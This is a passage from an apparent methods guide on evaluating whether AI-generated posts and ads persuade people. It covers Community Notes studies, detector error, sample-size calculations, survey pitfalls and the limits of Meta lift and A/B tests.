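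| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |

The adjustment accounts for topic, tone, images and videos, follower count, account age and several other features. It removes more than half of the lead in views and likes, so much of the raw difference probably reflects what the posts were about and who published them. It may also remove too much. If people use AI because it makes striking images easy to produce, the images are a mediator, and holding them constant leaves out part of AI's contribution.

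AI-generated posts got more likes mostly because they got more views. The average AI-generated post had 40% more views and 48% more likes, so it earned only about 5% more likes per view. In the same raw figures, it earned 17% fewer reposts per view, but after adjustment it earned about 3% more. Because the difference in reposts changes sign after adjustment, it is poor evidence that AI content provokes a stronger reaction in the people who see it.

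Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or videos, including many whose notes never won enough agreement for X to display them. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. The AI-generated share of images was 1.56 times as high among viral posts as among all noted posts, and the AI-generated share of videos was 1.25 times as high. Users tended to respond to AI-generated media with likes, while real pictures with false captions drew relatively more replies and reposts.

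The two studies make a good case that, among misleading posts that received notes, the AI-generated ones spread further than the others. But volunteers can only write notes about posts they have noticed, and that alone could create such a difference.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 misleading posts are AI-generated and 1,000 are made without AI. In each set, 900 posts get 1,000 views and 100 get 100,000. Volunteers write notes on half of the big posts in each set. They also note 10% of the small posts made without AI, but only 2% of the small AI-generated ones, which take more work to expose. Among the noted posts, the AI-generated ones average about 74,000 views and the others about 36,000. The AI-generated posts seem to spread twice as far only because volunteers noted a smaller share of the small ones.

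Some evidence fits this explanation. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts waited a median of 11 to 12 hours for their first note, compared with 8 to 10 hours for other misleading posts, and received fewer notes. But once someone had written a note, raters agreed more easily about AI-generated videos, so a sample restricted to helpful notes may include more obscure AI-generated posts than obscure posts of other kinds. This bias runs in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which of the two is larger.

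Neither study measured what anyone believed before or after seeing a post, so the extra virality doesn't establish the "underlying persuasive properties" that Drolsbach and colleagues suggest it points to. People can enjoy a fake video without believing it, and Drolsbach and colleagues' labels put 77% of AI-generated posts in the lowest category of believability, compared with 62% of the others. The labels also identified 19% of AI-generated posts as being about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. These labels are weak evidence about readers, because a language model assigned them after the researchers had told it that every post was misleading.

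Differences between accounts add to the problem. The accounts behind AI-generated posts had fewer followers on average (596,000 versus 882,000) and were more than a year younger. Adjusting for follower count doesn't account for who the followers are. Two accounts with 50,000 followers each may have audiences that react to the same fake in opposite ways.

Comparing each author's posts with that author's other posts removes the lasting differences between accounts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) did this for LinkedIn in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, using software that scores each text from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Among 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Ten post features accounted for 92% of that association, mainly greater length (60%) and fewer links (34%).

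The within-author comparison is an improvement, but authors may turn to AI for the posts they care about most, and Wu and colleagues make no causal claim. They also don't measure views, so the counts of reactions and comments would look the same whether readers dislike links or LinkedIn shows posts with links to fewer people.

### When the AI label is wrong

All of these studies also depend on knowing which posts are AI-generated. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model read the notes, and they counted a post as AI-generated if a helpful note referred to AI. This method can miss AI-generated posts whose notes don't mention AI. Chrysidis and colleagues, who based their labels on the post and its image as well as the note, found no explicit mention of AI in about 40% of the notes on images they classed as AI-generated. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI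 labels for images and 87% for videos.

Drolsbach and colleagues checked their labels by asking three people which of two posts looked more likely to be AI-generated. Comparing two posts is easier than judging one, and this check can't detect a fake that fooled both the volunteers and the checkers.

Automatic detectors don't reliably identify AI-generated images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on about 21,700 images, half of them AI-generated, and the detectors classified between 58% and 70% correctly. Performance also fell as image generators improved. A specialised detector called RINE caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false-alarm rate stayed around 30%.

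Errors of this size can hide most of a real difference. If a detector flags 400 of 1,000 AI-generated images and 300 of 1,000 real ones, AI-generated images make up 57% of the flagged set and 46% of the unflagged set. If AI-generated images got 100 more likes than real ones on average, the flagged images would then average only 11 more likes than the unflagged ones, even if the detector's errors were unrelated to popularity.

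Text detectors make mistakes too. The detector Wu and colleagues used labeled 23% of LinkedIn posts from 2025 and 2026 "AI-generated", but it also gave that label to 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT. If it still mislabels human writing at that rate, people wrote up to 23% of the recent posts it labeled "AI-generated".

Labelling mistakes are worse for a study of persuasion when they depend on the quality of the content. Volunteers and software will usually recognise a crude fake more easily than a convincing one. The convincing fakes then end up in the comparison group, so any minds they change are counted as an effect of human-made content.

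## Choose an outcome and calculate the sample size

Random assignment removes selection bias, but an experiment can still give misleading results if it measures the wrong outcome or includes too few people. The choice of outcome affects how many people are needed, because some outcomes vary so much from person to person that detecting a small effect requires a very large sample.

### What each outcome measures

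| Outcome | What it measures | Cost | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, likes and shares | Reactions on the platform | Almost nothing | The algorithm's choice of audience; angry or mocking reactions |
| Ratings of a message's quality | How convincing people think it is | One short survey | Liking for the style or for the conclusion |
| Attitudes before and after | Immediate change of opinion | A few paid minutes per person | Wish to please the researcher |
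| Attitudes weeks or months later | Lasting change | A further survey and a larger starting sample | People who don't come back |
| Purchases | Spending | Access to sales records, often for millions of people | Large random swings in spending |
| Petitions and donations | Willingness to act | A real cause and often money to give away | Generosity with the researcher's money |
| Votes | Support at the ballot box | A survey, or an experiment across whole areas | Secret ballots; false or mistaken reports |

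Platform data is the easiest to collect, but platforms can cut off access to it. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested four ads on X meant to win new followers for an account. X changed its data access during the study, so the researchers couldn't count follows for every ad and used clicks instead. The ads drew 296 clicks from 28,582 views (1.04%), which is only an upper limit on the share of viewers who followed.

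Many campaigns care most about votes, which researchers can sometimes measure directly. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) estimated with reasonably high precision that randomised social media ads had a small effect on vote share.

Comparing average donations only among donors can be misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues' study comparing AI with elite debaters also compared it with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The AI persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to donate, and the average donation among donors was 12.9 points higher. The second figure compares different sorts of people, since the AI's donors may include some whom a canvasser would not have persuaded. Averaging over everyone, with non-donors counted as zero, avoids this problem.

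### Whether clicks and ratings predict persuasion

Comments that increase clicks on a post can also reduce support for the organisation behind it. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) showed about a million Facebook users posts from a racial justice organisation with supportive comments, opposing comments, both or none. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 45% and the click-through rate by 15%. In a companion experiment with around 5,000 paid participants, opposing comments made attitudes less favourable to the organisation and cut donations by 7.5%. The two experiments involved different people, so they don't show that the same users clicked more and gave less. Still, an evaluator with only the Facebook figures would have chosen the posts with opposing comments, which reduced support in the companion experiment.

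Cheap engagement can also come from the wrong audience. Columbia Business School describes a study of public-health advertising in India in which showing an ad to a poorer or rural person cost almost twice as much. Advertisers who judged a campaign by reactions per dollar would have a reason to neglect those people.

Asking people to rate messages doesn't reliably fix this. El Fraihi and colleagues found that survey ratings of the appeal of their AI-written ads could differ from how users behaved on Meta's platforms. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, cite earlier evidence that ratings of political content's quality don't necessarily reflect how persuasive it is, and conclude that researchers should measure attitudes directly.

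The evidence in favour of ratings is weaker than it looks. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, and recommended ratings for testing campaigns. But a correlation across people doesn't establish which message works better. In this invented example, each post has two readers:

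| | Rating | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Funny video, first reader | 60 | 1 |
| Funny video, second reader | 80 | 3 |
| Factsheet, first reader | 50 | 2 |
| Factsheet, second reader | 70 | 4 |

People who give higher ratings tend to be persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.6 across the four readers. But the video gets the higher average rating (70 versus 60) and persuades people less (2 points versus 3).

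Attitudes are a better guide, but they may not predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect on signing. In the second, supplying facts about the issue was the most effective of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures.

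*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), by contrast, reviewed 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because a correlation of 0.05 across only 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. An evaluator who cares about behaviour should still measure it where possible.

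The choice of outcome also matters because a post can affect attitudes and behaviour in different people. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on behaviour came mostly from people who did. If a feed showed a post mainly to supporters, the post could look effective when measured by signatures but ineffective when measured by attitudes.

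### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose two groups of *n* people answer the same question, and the answers have a standard deviation (SD), or usual spread, of σ. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is the amount by which it typically varies through chance. By the usual two-sided 5% standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. If *d* is the effect in SDs, then d = 2.80 × √(2/n), and so

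n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² people per group.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) estimated effects of 0.36 SD for one openly persuasive chatbot conversation and 0.034 SD for covert persuasion during ordinary use. Detecting the first effect takes 15.7 / 0.36² ≈ 121 people per group, and detecting the second takes 15.7 / 0.034² ≈ 13,600, about 112 times as many.

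Comparing two messages requires a larger sample than comparing one message with nothing. If a human-written text moves people by 0.36 SD and an AI-written one moves them 10% more, the difference is 0.036 SD, and the experiment needs about 12,100 people per group.

Asking people for their opinion before they see the message can shrink the sample a great deal. Most of the spread in the final answers comes from differences that existed at the start, and a regression can remove it. If the earlier answers explain a share R² of the variance, the formula becomes

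n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d².

With three quarters of the variance explained, the required sample falls from 13,600 to 3,400 people per group. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants in the petition experiments about £12 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute survey costs £2 a person, so the smaller sample saves about £41,000 across both groups.

Assuming that earlier answers explain three quarters of the variance in later answers is optimistic but not unreasonable. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, a model that included earlier answers, the policy and the authorship label explained 67.7% of it. But participants gave both answers in the same sitting. Opinions drift over several months, and if earlier answers explain only half the variance, the required sample is 6,800 per group.

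Partial exposure pushes the number back up. Many people assigned to see a post will never open the app or scroll far enough. The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference between randomly assigned groups, whether or not each person received the treatment. If 60% of the message group see the post, nobody in the control group does, and the post affects only those who see it, then

intent-to-treat effect = 0.6 × effect on those exposed.

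If 60% of people see the post, the sample has to be 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as large, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If only 10% see it, the sample has to be 100 times as large.

| People per group for 80% power | 0.36 SD per exposure | 0.034 SD per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | 121 | 13,600 |
| Everyone exposed, baseline explains 75% | 30 | 3,400 |
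| 60% exposed | 336 | 37,700 |
| 60% exposed, baseline explains 75% | 84 | 9,400 |

Dropping unexposed people from only the message group would bring back selection bias. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) recommend a placebo control as one remedy for the often prohibitive cost of common designs. The control group receives an unrelated message, such as a recycling reminder, through the same channel, and researchers compare only the people in each group who received their message. At 60% exposure and without baseline answers, this design requires about 22,600 people per group instead of 37,700. It works only if the same kinds of people receive both messages, which an ad platform's delivery algorithm may prevent.

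### How often field tests are too small

Advertisers have faced this problem for years, with larger budgets than most researchers have. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online field experiments, costing $2.8 million in total, with large US retailers and financial firms. The typical retail campaign cost 14 cents a person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents a person. Individual spending averaged $7 with an SD of $75, so a 35-cent increase was an effect of 0.0047 SD. For an effect that small, the formula gives about 720,000 people per group.

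Nine of the 25 experiments were so small that they would most likely have failed to detect any effect if the ads had just broken even. Ten had enough power to detect an effect of that size. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have needed to be nine times larger to do so. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

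Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. With 100,000 people per group, the typical campaign's estimated effect would have to reach about 55 cents to be significant, even by the lenient one-sided test that Lewis and Rao used. Since the true effect is 35 cents, every significant positive result would overstate it by more than half.

Without randomisation, selection bias can be much larger than effects this small. In another of their examples, an ad pays for itself if it wins one customer per 6,000 people. A 10-percentage-point difference between viewers and non-viewers in how likely they were to buy anyway would be 600 times as large as that effect.

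Attitude ratings usually vary much less than spending, so a survey can detect persuasion with thousands of people instead of millions. A campaign that measures an AI-written ad's effect on sales or donations and finds nothing may have had too small a sample to detect the effect, a problem advertisers also face.

### Dropouts, polite answers and flexible analysis

Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if people stay in their groups. Suppose a post changes nobody's mind, and half of the 1,000 people in each group agree with it. If 100 opponents in the message group quit in annoyance, agreement there becomes 500 out of 900, or 55.6%, and the post appears to have raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

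In the first petition experiment, 4.0% of participants dropped out after assignment. If the rate was the same in both groups, the effect would still be about 8 points in the worst case, where every dropout from the AI group would have refused to sign and every dropout from the control group would have signed. The same dropout rate could account for all of a 1-point effect, so studies of small effects need to check whether similar numbers and kinds of people left each group.

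Researchers can also create the same problem by excluding participants. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told participants, at random, that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one. When the researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points. The first estimate is safer because the exclusions removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and the 74 may have been unusually sceptical readers.

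Participants may also guess the purpose of a study and give the answer they think the researcher wants. In the labelling experiment, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, but every participant read a message, so some of that increase may come from people trying to please the researcher. This should have little effect on the comparison between labels, provided the labels didn't change how eager people were to please.

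The survey also reminded participants of their earlier answer before asking again, which might lead some people to repeat it and others to think they should change it. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared survey designs across six studies and found that measuring opinions before and after the treatment greatly increased precision with little or no bias. That is good evidence for using baseline questions, but comparing designs can't rule out an urge to please that affects all of them equally. Measuring opinions in a separate survey that doesn't mention the message gives participants fewer clues about the study's purpose.

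To preregister a study, researchers publicly record their main outcome, sample size, exclusions and analysis before they see the results. This limits false positives, because without such a record they can test many outcomes and report whichever one was significant. With 20 independent outcomes, no real effects and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

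Even careful studies can produce results that look like chance. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They report in a brief for the Cato Institute that removing only the ads aimed at advertisers' own lists of people may have slightly raised reported voting for Trump among Facebook users. They suspect this result was due to chance, partly because removing all political ads had no such effect.

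### How to read a null result

A non-significant result may mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, helps distinguish the two. With 121 people per group and no baseline answers, it extends about 0.25 SD each way. Even if such a study estimated the effect of covert persuasion at exactly zero, the interval would include effects up to about seven times the 0.034 SD found in the larger experiment.

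Evaluators should therefore decide in advance on the smallest effect worth knowing about, and check whether the interval excludes it. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. The interval for that difference runs from −2.89 to 0.80, so the AI label could have removed more than a quarter of the 10.7-point effect that messages had with the human label. The title's claim that labelling "does not reduce" persuasion is stronger than this interval allows.

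For a law that requires labels only on AI-generated content, the comparison between the AI label and no label is more relevant. The estimated difference is 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96, and messages without a label raised support by 9.35 points. A legislator can conclude that labels probably won't halve the persuasive effect of such messages, but can't tell whether they would reduce it by 10%.

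## Compare messages through an advertising platform

Meta and other advertising platforms let anyone who buys ads run experiments on people who don't know they are in a study. Their testing tools look alike but randomise different things. Some can measure an ad's effect on the people who see it, but none automatically shows which of two ads is better worded.

### How a lift test works

Suppose a charity has an AI-written ad that urges people to get a flu jab. Burtch and colleagues describe what happens if the charity orders a lift test from Meta:

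1. Meta splits the target audience at random into a test group and a control group. It combines each user's ID with a random number that is unique to the test and scrambles the result, so a person's group in one test has no bearing on their group in another.
2. When a user in either group is due to see an ad, Meta runs its usual auction, with the charity's ad included.
3. If the charity's ad wins, Meta shows it to users in the test group. For users in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up.
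4. Meta compares the outcomes of everyone who entered the test, whether or not they saw the ad.

The algorithm still favors some users over others, but it does so in the same way in both groups, so this selection doesn't bias the comparison. The usual outcomes are website visits, app installations and purchases. A variant called Brand Lift surveys users on the platform, which makes it more useful for studying persuasion.

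The result is an intent-to-treat effect, so if the ad reaches 10% of users and raises their intention to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points, the two groups differ by only 0.2 points.

In *Ghost Ads* (2017), Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer proposed that the platform record a "ghost" each time a control user would have seen the ad. The evaluator can then compare people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it, and measure the 2-point effect directly. At 10% exposure, this takes about 10 times as many eligible people as a test in which everyone sees the ad, instead of 100 times as many. Meta's control group relies on the same idea, but Meta reports the diluted difference. Dividing the diluted 0.2 points by the 10% exposure rate recovers the 2 points but doesn't remove the extra noise.

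Advertisers used to rely on placebo ads instead, but the platform chooses an audience for those too. Braun and Schwartz included two placebos when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit in 2018. Women made up 57.0% of the people who saw the one about school attendance, but 50.8% of those who saw the one for a youth sports league.

### Where the randomisation stops in an A/B test

An A/B test also begins by splitting eligible users at random, so the two groups are alike. One group can see only ad A and the other only ad B. If ad A wins an auction for someone in B's group, the platform withholds it.

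Randomly splitting users into groups can't prevent divergent delivery, because the platform then picks the users within each group that it rates most suitable for that group's ad.

A/B tests also count only the purchases that the platform attributes to an ad, while lift tests count every purchase in both groups. In an example from Burtch and colleagues, ad A costs $250 and gets 20 purchases, while ad B costs $180 and gets 30. B wins the A/B test, at $6 per purchase against $12.50 for A. But suppose 25 of B's customers would have bought anyway and none of A's would have. Then A added 20 customers at $12.50 each, and B added only 5 at $36 each. An A/B test can't reveal this because it has no group without ads.

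### Why two valid lift tests can mislead

Running separate lift tests for the AI ad and the human ad accounts for people who would have acted anyway. Each test gives a valid estimate for the audience its ad reached. But the difference between the two estimates still reflects both the content of the ads and differences between their audiences.

In the tram line example, suppose an AI ad and a human ad are equally persuasive. Each moves motorists by 3 points and enthusiasts by 1, but motorists make up 70% of the people who see the AI ad and 30% of those who see the human ad.

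AI ad: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points

Human ad: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 points

Both figures are correct, yet the AI ad appears to be 50% more persuasive. With two kinds of people, the difference between the lifts is

When a platform shows two ads to different mixes of motorists and enthusiasts, the AI ad's average effect on its audience minus the human ad's average effect on its own audience is the sum of two terms. The first is the average difference between the two ads' effects on the AI ad's audience. The second is the difference in the share of motorists (the AI ad's audience minus the human ad's), multiplied by the difference between the human ad's effect on motorists and its effect on enthusiasts (motorists minus enthusiasts).

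In this example, the difference is 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, all of it due to the audience. Differences in the mix of people who see each message can even reverse the messages' ranking, as in Braun and Schwartz's example of Poets and Quants.

Braun and Schwartz argue that such reversals may be more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign. An algorithm can normally stop showing an ad that appears weak, but a test requires it to keep showing the ad, so it targets people who respond readily to almost anything. In their simulations, showing the two ads to different mixes of people distorted the comparison only when one type of user was more responsive overall.

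The Detroit experiment had a separate control group for each of its 14 ads, but the audiences still differed. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer. Braun and Schwartz could detect this only because Facebook reported results by gender. Reweighting the results by gender would not correct for all the traits the platform uses but doesn't report.

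### How much the audiences differ

Burtch and colleagues could examine many more traits because they had access to Meta's own data. They looked at 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age, gender and number of friends, and at 72 numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user. For each trait, they calculated the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If one ad's viewers average 300 friends and the other's average 340, and the standard deviation is 200, the standardised difference is 0.2. Researchers often treat anything above 0.2 as meaningful.

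| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Test and control group | Viewers of each ad |
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Standardised differences above 0.2 | 0.16% | 22% |
| Statistically significant differences | 5% | 25% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the differences significant, so the lift tests look properly randomised. But this result comes from comparing each ad's test group with its own control group, so it isn't evidence that the audiences of two separate lift tests resemble each other.

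The 22% for A/B tests is harder to interpret. Many advertisers deliberately gave their two ads different audiences, goals or budgets. Some tests were also tiny, because Burtch and colleagues accepted as few as 30 views per ad. At that size, a standardised difference would exceed 0.2 by chance about 44% of the time. The share of significant differences is better evidence of real imbalance because significance tests account for sample size.

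A standard of 0.2 is also lenient for a study of persuasion. If the AI ad's viewers were already 0.2 SD more favourable to vaccination than the other ad's viewers, they would score nearly 0.2 SD higher in a survey afterwards even if neither ad had changed anyone's mind. A 0.2 SD gap is almost six times the effect that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert chatbot persuasion, which was 0.034 SD.

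### Which settings reduce the imbalance

Giving both ads identical settings doesn't reliably help. The table shows the share of standardised differences above 0.2 in A/B tests, grouped by the objective the advertiser set for the algorithm.

| Goal of both ads | Same goal only | Same goal, audience, budget and bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% |
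| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% |

Identical settings made a large difference only for awareness campaigns. To optimize for clicks, an algorithm has to predict who will click on each ad. Optimizing for reach, which is a form of awareness, requires less selection because the goal is to show the ad to as many different people as possible.

Even among the 612 awareness tests with identical settings, 18% of the differences were significant. Burtch and colleagues therefore narrowed the set to tests in which each ad was a single still image and users saw it no more than 1.037 times on average. Only three tests qualified, and none of their standardised differences exceeded 0.2. A search through two years of older data found 17 more qualifying tests, in which 2.8% of the differences exceeded 0.2. One of the researchers also designed and ran a test with five ads, shown only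 in the Facebook news feed, and again found no sign of imbalance.

These 21 tests are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers also had only 1% of the ad views for the older tests and the purpose-built one. The purpose-built test had 1.8 million views, or about 3,600 sampled views per ad. With samples of that size, the researchers could easily miss a gap of less than about 0.07 SD on any one trait.

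The researchers' ties to Meta also matter here, especially since three of them own its stock. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because Meta doesn't give advertisers the 72 numbers. But Burtch and colleagues don't claim that their settings guarantee balance, and they advise treating an A/B test as one piece of evidence among several.

Before these results came out, Braun and Schwartz described claims that certain settings can ensure balance as "at best, conjecture". They cited Orazi and Johnston (2020), who had recommended optimising for reach but whose own audiences still differed in age and gender. Burtch and colleagues reply that Orazi and Johnston let Meta decide where each ad appeared, so one ad could run more on Instagram and the other more on Facebook. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has rerun the earlier tests to check it.

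Braun and Schwartz also doubt that platforms will ever offer a switch to turn off divergent delivery, because divergent delivery earns them money. An insider at a major platform recalled hearing that such a switch would take two to three years of engineering work.

Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*. As El Fraihi and colleagues summarise it, Meta's A/B tests aren't true randomised experiments, because the algorithm keeps optimising within each group.

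Both sides agree that an A/B test with ordinary settings doesn't isolate the effect of content. They disagree about whether strict settings come close enough, and 21 tests aren't enough to settle that. Meanwhile, researchers can at least report how they ran their tests. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, object less to the tests than to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, announces guidelines to help researchers and journal editors decide how much weight to give such results.

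### What happened when AI-written ads ran on Meta

El Fraihi and colleagues ran one of the few tests of AI-written messages on a real ad platform. They gave 20 non-political *Guardian* articles to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote 780 ads. Of these, 720 addressed women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over, and the other 60 addressed everyone. GPT-4o scored the ads, and the researchers ran high-scoring ones for one travel article.

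The models tailored ads by changing the tone, adding themes that weren't in the article (such as nostalgia for older readers), or emphasising details from the article that might interest the group. Each audience had its own A/B test, which compared these three versions, a general text and an image without text. All five ads had the same budget of €20 a day for three days, and the campaign's goal was engagement. The table gives the share of viewers who reacted in any way.

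| Audience in the UK | Image only | General text | Tailored tone | Added themes | Chosen details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect. A tailored tone did significantly worse among older adults, though the image alone did no better there. Tailored ads usually cost less per reaction. Among young adults, for example, a reaction cost €0.10 with a tailored tone and €0.13 with the general text.

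Tailoring could still be useful despite these results, because each ad reached only 482 to 816 people. With 600 viewers per ad, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two ads extends almost 5 percentage points each way, so the true gain could be large enough that many advertisers would pay for it.

The researchers also asked 200 people from each group to choose among the four ads with text. Men, women and young adults chose the general text most often, giving it 37% to 42% of their choices, but on Meta it had the lowest engagement of all five ads among women and young adults. Older adults thought that people like them would prefer the tailored tone, which had the lowest engagement of the four texts in their group on Meta. The survey may still be right, because its participants compared the ads side by side, while each Meta user saw only one ad and Meta chose which users saw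 it. Neither method measured whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

In the last experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues removed all targeting except the country and recorded whom Meta showed the ads to. They ran 30 copies of each ad for 12 hours. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the image alone and 54.4% for the ad in a tone tailored to women, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Emphasising details for young adults raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. Tailoring had the opposite effect for older adults, whose share fell from 14.1% to about 8% when the ad had a tone or themes meant for them.

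The baseline ad had no text, so part of each shift may come from adding any text at all. Comparing the two tailored tones is cleaner because both ads had text. The audience was 64.2% male for the version aimed at men, about 10 percentage points higher than for the version aimed at women.

This experiment identifies an effect of the AI's wording because the audience is the outcome, so differences in audience don't bias the result. The engagement tests can't isolate the effect of wording, as El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge. They used identical settings with an engagement goal, and Burtch and colleagues found that 27.6% of standardised differences were above 0.2 in tests of that kind. The engagement tests also had no group without ads, so they don't measure lift, and no human-written ads, so they don't show whether AI writes better ads than people do. A comparison on the ad network Taboola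 included both AI and human ads, but it matched similar ads instead of assigning them at random.

### How to test an AI ad against a human one

No test described here has compared AI and human ads under the strict settings. *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, the September 2026 version of Donati and Song's study of Facebook comments, provides a good model for one. Its ads were identical apart from the comments under them, so the algorithm had little basis for treating them differently. Comparing AI and human ads is harder because differences in wording can attract different audiences.

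An evaluator should start with several AI ads and several human ads, all with the same image, link and format, because a result from one ad of each kind may not hold for others. Donati and Song used three sets of comments for each condition and checked that their results held when they left out any one set. The evaluator should also be equally selective with AI and human ads. If they pick the best of 60 AI drafts but use the only human draft, the AI ad may win because it was chosen from more drafts.

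The next step is to divide the audience into separate areas and use the platform's A/B tool to randomise within each one. Donati and Song formed 18 groups of ZIP codes with similar voting patterns and racial composition. They used each ZIP code only once, to keep people from seeing more than one version.

Researchers should give every ad the same budget, bid, start time and schedule, optimise for reach, and cap views at one per person. They should use still images, since reactions to videos can affect how the platform delivers the ads. They should also choose the placement by hand, for example only the Facebook news feed, as a member of Burtch's team did in a purpose-built test.

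The next step is to buy enough views to reach almost everyone in each randomly assigned group, which leaves the platform little choice over who sees each ad. Donati and Song reached about a million people with 72 ads at roughly $150 each, or $11,000 in total. Their most cautious estimate is that this was 95% of the available audience, but it is rough, because other combinations of Meta's figures put coverage as high as 117%, which is impossible. People also saw the ads 1.12 times on average despite the cap, so the test would have failed Burtch and colleagues' strictest condition.

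Researchers should keep viewers from influencing each other while the ads run, because an early angry comment under the AI ad would become part of what later viewers see. Donati and Song's software hid new comments as soon as they appeared. Every ad should also start with similar numbers of shares and reactions, as theirs did.

Afterwards, compare the ads' audiences on every trait the platform reports. For Meta, Burtch and colleagues suggest treating a test with suspicion if the *t*-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) exceeds 1.5 for gender or any age group. This rule is so strict that, with gender and six age groups to compare, a perfectly randomised test would fail it more than half the time. In a very large test, the size of a gap is more informative than its *t*-statistic. Across Donati and Song's four conditions, the share of men ranged only from 52.2% to 52.5%.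 With over 260,000 people per condition, that gap gives a *t*-statistic of about 2 if each person counts as independent, but it is too small to explain a 15% rise in clicks.

Donati and Song also checked whether the platform had shown the versions to different kinds of people. Facebook users can't read the comments under an ad until they expand it, so supportive and opposing comments should lead equally many people to expand it. Both raised the share who expanded the ad by about 0.05 percentage points. The increases would probably have differed if the platform had shown the versions to very different people. An evaluator could run a similar check by giving the AI and human texts the same opening line and placing the rest behind a "see more" button. This check would be weaker, though, because the platform can use the hidden text to choose an audience.

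Finally, evaluators should measure persuasion with a survey. In Donati and Song's companion experiment, where 3,868 people completed the survey, the opposing comments that raised clicks on Facebook moved attitudes about 0.12 SD away from the organisation's position. The three groups had 1,189, 1,287 and 1,392 people. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a spread that large would occur about once in 3,000 experiments. The groups had similar characteristics at the start, so the damage to the results may be small, but evaluators should check the number of people in each group as well as their traits.

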